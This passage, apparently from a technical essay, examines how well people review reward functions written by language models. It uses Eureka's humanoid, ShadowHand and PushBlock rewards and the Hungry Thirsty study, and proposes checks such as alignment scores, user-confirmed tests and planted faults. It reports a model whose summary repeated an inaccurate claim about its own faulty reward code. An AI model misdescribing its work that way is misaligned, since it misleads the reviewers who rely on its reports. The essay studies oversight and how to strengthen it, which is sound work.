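In the fourth round the model added a penalty "for not using both legs equally". If *a* and *b* are the two joint positions, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the bonus and the penalty together come to

|*a* − *b*| − |*a* + *b* − 1|

This reaches its maximum of 1 when one joint is at its upper limit and the other is at or below the middle of its range. It is never above 0 when the joints are in equal positions. So the two terms together reward the robot for holding these joints in unequal positions, which is nearly the opposite of what the second comment describes.

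A smaller fault is that the penalty for joints at their limits covers only the upper limits of 20 of the 21 joints. The terms for forward speed, upright posture, low torso and fast rotation use the right positions.

The person in the dialogue read enough to notice that the model had deleted the penalty for a low torso, but missed that it had also deleted the height bonus. They never objected to the foot penalty or the alternating-legs bonus, which use the wrong positions in the observation and appear in every version from the second to the last. To find the error in the foot penalty, a reviewer would have had to open the observation code and add up the lengths of its parts. The model's summary didn't help, because it repeated the claim that the function penalized jumping.

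However, the behaviour improved, and most viewers preferred the final robot to the one from automatic Eureka. The correct terms probably explain this. At the final robot's speed, the speed term is worth about 5.6 per step and the posture bonus up to 2, while the two leg terms together add at most 1. The rules for a low torso and fast rotation are stronger, since either can replace the whole reward for a step with −1. Anyone who only wanted this robot lost little by approving the code, but the foot penalty would barely help someone who reused it for a robot that had to keep a foot on the ground.

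### Wrong code that trains a good policy

Another reward function in the Eureka paper makes it harder to decide what counts as faulty. It was written for ShadowHand, an object-turning task, and scored 1.45 on the scale where the expert's reward scores 1.

The simulator stores each orientation as a list of four numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a number *d*, which is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. The reward for orientation is

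exp(−0.5 × min(*d*, 1 − *d*))

According to the comment in the code, the minimum lies between 0 and 1, but it can be as low as −1. As a result, the reward is 1 both when *d* is 1, a perfect match, and when *d* is 0, the worst possible mismatch. It falls to 0.78 in between.

The reward still peaks, at about 1.65, when *d* is −1, which is also a true match. That may be why the hand learned the task. A reviewer who understood the mathematics would have had good reason to reject this function, but rejecting it would have discarded one of Eureka's better results.

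Whether that would have been a mistake depends on what the approval is for. The trained policy's success rate matters more than the formula if the user only needs a hand that turns objects, but the formula matters a great deal if someone will train other hands with the same code. The share of faults a reviewer catches is not very informative until the reviewer knows which of these faults to look for.

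### Why human review may fail

The argument that review fails has three premises: reviewers often can't recognise a faulty reward, they don't look closely enough, and nothing later in the process catches what they miss.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experts' mistakes. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to write a reward function for a task called Hungry Thirsty. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry.

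A reward function for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 16 of the 30 experts (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy didn't match the task in every layout of the grid.

One expert gave the agent a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, and 1 for being neither. The ranking looks sensible, but an agent can earn positive reward by staying at the water and drinking. It is then hungry all the time but thirsty only about a tenth of the time, so it earns roughly 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

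In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that gets there without becoming thirsty earns 2.7 on the way and about 9 while eating until it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the way back. The whole trip earns about 2.7 over some 28 steps, or 0.1 per step, and thirst cuts many trips short. The agent therefore does better by never eating, and Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking indefinitely.

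They found that 83% of the experts set numbers this way, judging how good each situation was on its own, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A reviewer with the same habit would agree with the ranking of those four numbers and approve them.

Writing a reward differs from reviewing one, though. A flaw may be easier to spot in someone else's work, and these experts had other decisions to make in the same hour, such as which algorithm to use. The 2025 study by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues is closer to a review, because its participants chose between finished reward functions. Without the alignment score, they picked the better one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the 11 made no mistakes, so some people can do this well without help.

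As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer judged single reward functions with the same accuracy, approving 35% of the faulty ones and sending back 35% of the good ones. If 20% of the functions were faulty to begin with, about 12% of the approved ones would be faulty.

People designed the rewards in both studies. A language model's reward code usually has more terms, with fluent comments that explain them, and it isn't clear whether this makes faults easier or harder to find.

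There is much less evidence for the second premise, that reviewers don't look closely. Participants in the 2025 study complained that comparing reward functions was slow and tedious, which gives people a reason to skip it. Reviewers of generated code can also read the model's summary instead of the code. But the person who corrected the humanoid evidently looked at the code, and nobody seems to have measured how closely people read model-written reward functions.

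The third premise holds only for some faults. Eureka's humanoid code ran without errors, so an automatic check would have passed it, and its faults weren't obvious in the videos. But if a faulty reward trains a robot that plainly doesn't do the task, a fitness function or anyone watching will detect the fault. These checks miss faults that leave the behaviour looking acceptable in the situations someone happens to test.

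The premises are a good reason not to rely on an unaided reading of the code, but they don't show that review is useless. Faults are probably rarer with current models, which could find many of them if asked to check. If only 2% of rewards were faulty, a reviewer who caught 30% of the faulty ones would approve a set in which only about 1.4% were faulty. But a model that checks code against its comments would miss cases where the comments don't describe what the user wants.

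### Whether readable code is safer

Ma and colleagues argue in the Eureka paper that generated rewards are easier to check than the human-written ones they replace. Their example is PushBlock, a task for a pair of robot hands. The human reward takes about 40 inputs, most of which have no effect on the result, and contains several abandoned formulas left in as comments. Eureka's version, which they call "clean and interpretable", takes five inputs and has a clear comment for each part.

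Eureka's reward is easier to read than the human one, but it doesn't seem to match the task. PushBlock has two blocks, and its fitness function gives full marks only if both the left and the right distance to the goal are small. Without its unused code, the human reward is a short sum that includes the left block's distance from the left goal and the right block's distance from the right goal. Eureka's reward uses the position of only one object and has no term for a second block. It rewards that object for being close to both goals, which is impossible at the same time, and the goal terms are highest when the object is at either goal.

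This reward might still have trained a useful policy, as the one for ShadowHand did. The task description may have contributed to the problem, since it mentions "two hands and two blocks" but then refers to pushing "the block" to its goal. A clarifying question about the number of blocks would have taken a few seconds to answer.

The example supports part of the reply, because the function has five inputs and tidy names, and a reader can find the missing block in about a minute, whereas the human code takes patience to follow. But Ma and colleagues printed this function to show how easy it is to inspect, and they don't comment on the missing block. Readable code makes a reviewer more likely to catch a fault only if the reviewer compares the code with the task.

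### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

The trajectory alignment coefficient gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, namely a person's ranking of recorded runs. The simple formula, (*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*), assumes that there are no ties. The full one allows for them:

σ = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*₀)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*₀))

*P* is again the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X*₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and *Y*₀ is the number that only the person ties.

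Ties matter for rewards that measure only success. Suppose a person ranks four runs from best to worst, and the reward gives the two best runs the same total and the two worst the same lower total. The reward agrees with the person on four of the six pairs and ties the other two, so the score is 4/√(6 × 4), or about 0.82. The score is below 1 because the reward gives a near miss the same total as a hopeless failure.

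Some differences that shouldn't affect a decision to approve don't affect the score either. Doubling every reward leaves the score unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, as long as the two runs in each pair start in the same state (or in states drawn from the same distribution). If they start in different states, shaping can reverse their order and change the score, even though the best policy stays the same.

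In the 2025 study, practitioners chose the better reward function 65% of the time without the score, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. Most participants liked the version with the chart best. It showed them which runs the reward function had ranked wrongly. Two people found the score alone too condensed to be much use.

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because both the "expert" ranking and the definition of the better reward came from the task's own measure of success. The score therefore gave participants a strong hint about the right answer. A real person's ranking would contain mistakes, which would lower a correct reward's score. The later spacecraft-landing study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues is more realistic in this respect because a person chose between the videos. The score still helped in that study.

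The number of judgements needed is also larger than it first appears. The 2025 study used a ranking of only 12 runs, but these form 66 pairs, and sorting them takes about 30 well-chosen comparisons. In Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues needed about 100 choices for the score to be useful, but the filter had only 30 in the last round and none in the first. Scoring each new reward against old choices takes almost no work, but a user who wants a single robot for an afternoon may never make enough choices.

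A high score also applies only to the pairs that the person judged. Muslimani, Du and colleagues prove something that makes this precise. They train a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient,

average of *y* × tanh(α(*G*₁ − *G*₂))

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the total rewards of two runs, *y* is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how sharply the function responds to a difference. If the person makes no mistakes, then in the limit of very large α the best reward functions by this measure are exactly those that rank every recorded pair as the person did. That set includes functions that disagree completely about runs nobody recorded.

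For the humanoid, the score would have revealed the broken foot penalty only if the person had compared runs that differed in foot contact and cared about the difference. If a language model revises its code to raise the score on one set of choices, the reviewer needs to check the result on a separate set, because the score on the first set now measures how well the model fitted those choices.

### Finding situations where a reward fails

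Whether a reviewer notices a faulty reward can depend on which situations they test. Booth and colleagues checked each expert's reward in several layouts of the grid. In the easier layouts, with the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right policy, but only 14 did in the hardest, with the two in opposite corners.

A reviewer who tested all 30 rewards in an easy layout would have rejected 5 of the 16 faulty ones (31%) and approved 25 rewards, 11 of them faulty. The same reviewer, with no more skill, would have caught all 16 by testing in the hardest layout.

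Choosing that test is easy on a small grid but hard for a racing game. Booth and colleagues point to a 2021 method by He and Dragan that finds environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the expert, who can then revise the reward. In this approach, reward design continues after the first version, and each failure provides new information about what the designer meant.

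A search for starting positions that distinguish between a language model's candidate reward functions could begin with situations that the task description doesn't mention.

The reviewer still has to recognise the failure. In Hungry Thirsty, a counter of the steps the agent spends hungry makes this easy. When the task calls for good sportsmanship, a reviewer may watch an agent block another car and not be sure whether to object.

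### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

Directing reviewers' attention to particular features of the task can also help them. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, does this for robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. As in their work on choosing questions, a feature the person neglected is hard to distinguish from one they don't care about, because both vary a lot between demonstrations.

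The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulated runs in which the robot either pursued or ignored the feature, because variation that is large for one feature may be normal for another. To find the set of features the person most likely neglected, it multiplies the probability of the observed variation by a prior probability from a language model, which estimates which features are relevant to the task.

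The robot then names those features in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind, and the method gives the old and new demonstrations different weights for each feature. Merker and colleagues report that people gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than with no guidance or after only watching the robot.

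The method doesn't involve reward code, but a similar explanation is easier to produce for code. A program can change one input at a time and record whether the reward ever changes. For the final humanoid reward, this would show that the foot sensors have no effect. A reviewer who read "The foot sensors don't affect this reward" next to a comment about feet leaving the ground would know something was wrong without counting positions in a list.

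The same check would turn up gaps in the user's intent. The humanoid reward also doesn't account for the robot's direction relative to its target, so it rewards running forwards whichever way the robot faces. The task description doesn't mention a direction either, but the fitness function measures progress towards the target. Only the user can say whether direction matters, and they could easily answer the question "Should it run towards the target?"

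Comparing successive versions of the reward code would be just as simple. When the model dropped two terms from the humanoid reward in the fourth round, a program could have listed both, so the person wouldn't have had to remember them.

### Tests that the user confirms

Users can also check a reward function without reading code, by confirming statements about which situations should score higher. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method asks users whether a program should give a certain output for a certain input. Most people would find it hard to judge an exact reward value, but natural to compare two situations. A language model could propose "A robot with one foot on the ground should score higher than the same robot with both feet in the air". If the user agrees, a computer can calculate both rewards and check that the first is higher.

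Checking the code this way takes no training, and it would have caught several of the faults in Eureka's code. The foot penalty fails the test just described because changing the foot sensors doesn't change the reward. The earlier penalty for spinning an object too fast fails a test that compares a speed slightly above the limit with one far above it. In PushBlock, moving the second block to its goal should raise the reward, but the reward stays the same if the code tracks only the other block.

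It is also useful if a user rejects a proposed test. Someone who wants a humanoid to run naturally would reject the test about feet, since runners leave the ground. They would then know that the penalty was a bad idea before finding out that it doesn't work.

Comparisons of single moments would miss the fault in the expert's reward for Hungry Thirsty, however, because that reward ranks the four situations exactly as the expert intended. The fault appears only when the rewards add up over time. Some tests therefore have to compare whole runs, such as one in which the agent keeps drinking and one in which it walks to the food and eats. A user who confirms that the second run is better gives the kind of judgement that the alignment coefficient uses, on a pair of runs chosen to expose a likely fault.

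A language model that misread the task may propose tests based on the same misreading. If it misreads PushBlock as having one block, it won't suggest a test with two. Tests from a second model given only the task description would at least not copy assumptions from the code.

### Planting faults to measure reviewers

The most direct way to test whether a reviewer checks reward functions before approving them is to give the reviewer some with known faults. A system could mix these with ordinary ones, record which the reviewer rejects, and reveal the planted faults before anyone trains on them. The ordinary functions are needed to measure how often the reviewer rejects good ones.

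The planted errors could be modeled on real mistakes: a minus sign in the wrong place, a position that belongs to another sensor, a term missing since the last version, or a set of rewards that encourages the agent to wait. Each kind needs its own catch rate, since a reviewer may notice every missing term but no wrong positions. The functions that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty would be especially useful, because their faults weren't made up for a test. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues used the same collection in their study, but their participants knew they had to choose one of two functions. Spotting a fault is harder for a reviewer who sees one function at a time and expects most of them to be fine.

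A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate needs a fair number of planted faults. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 20, the estimated rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. A small sample can still reveal a very poor check. A reviewer who misses all of 10 planted faults probably catches fewer than a third of faults of that kind. In the earlier example, where 20% of rewards are faulty, at least 14% of the approved rewards would then be faulty.

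Planting faults in reward code is practical for a company whose staff review rewards every week, but someone training a single robot at home would spend more time on the planted faults than on their own reward. Confirming a few tests written in plain language would be a better use of that person's time.
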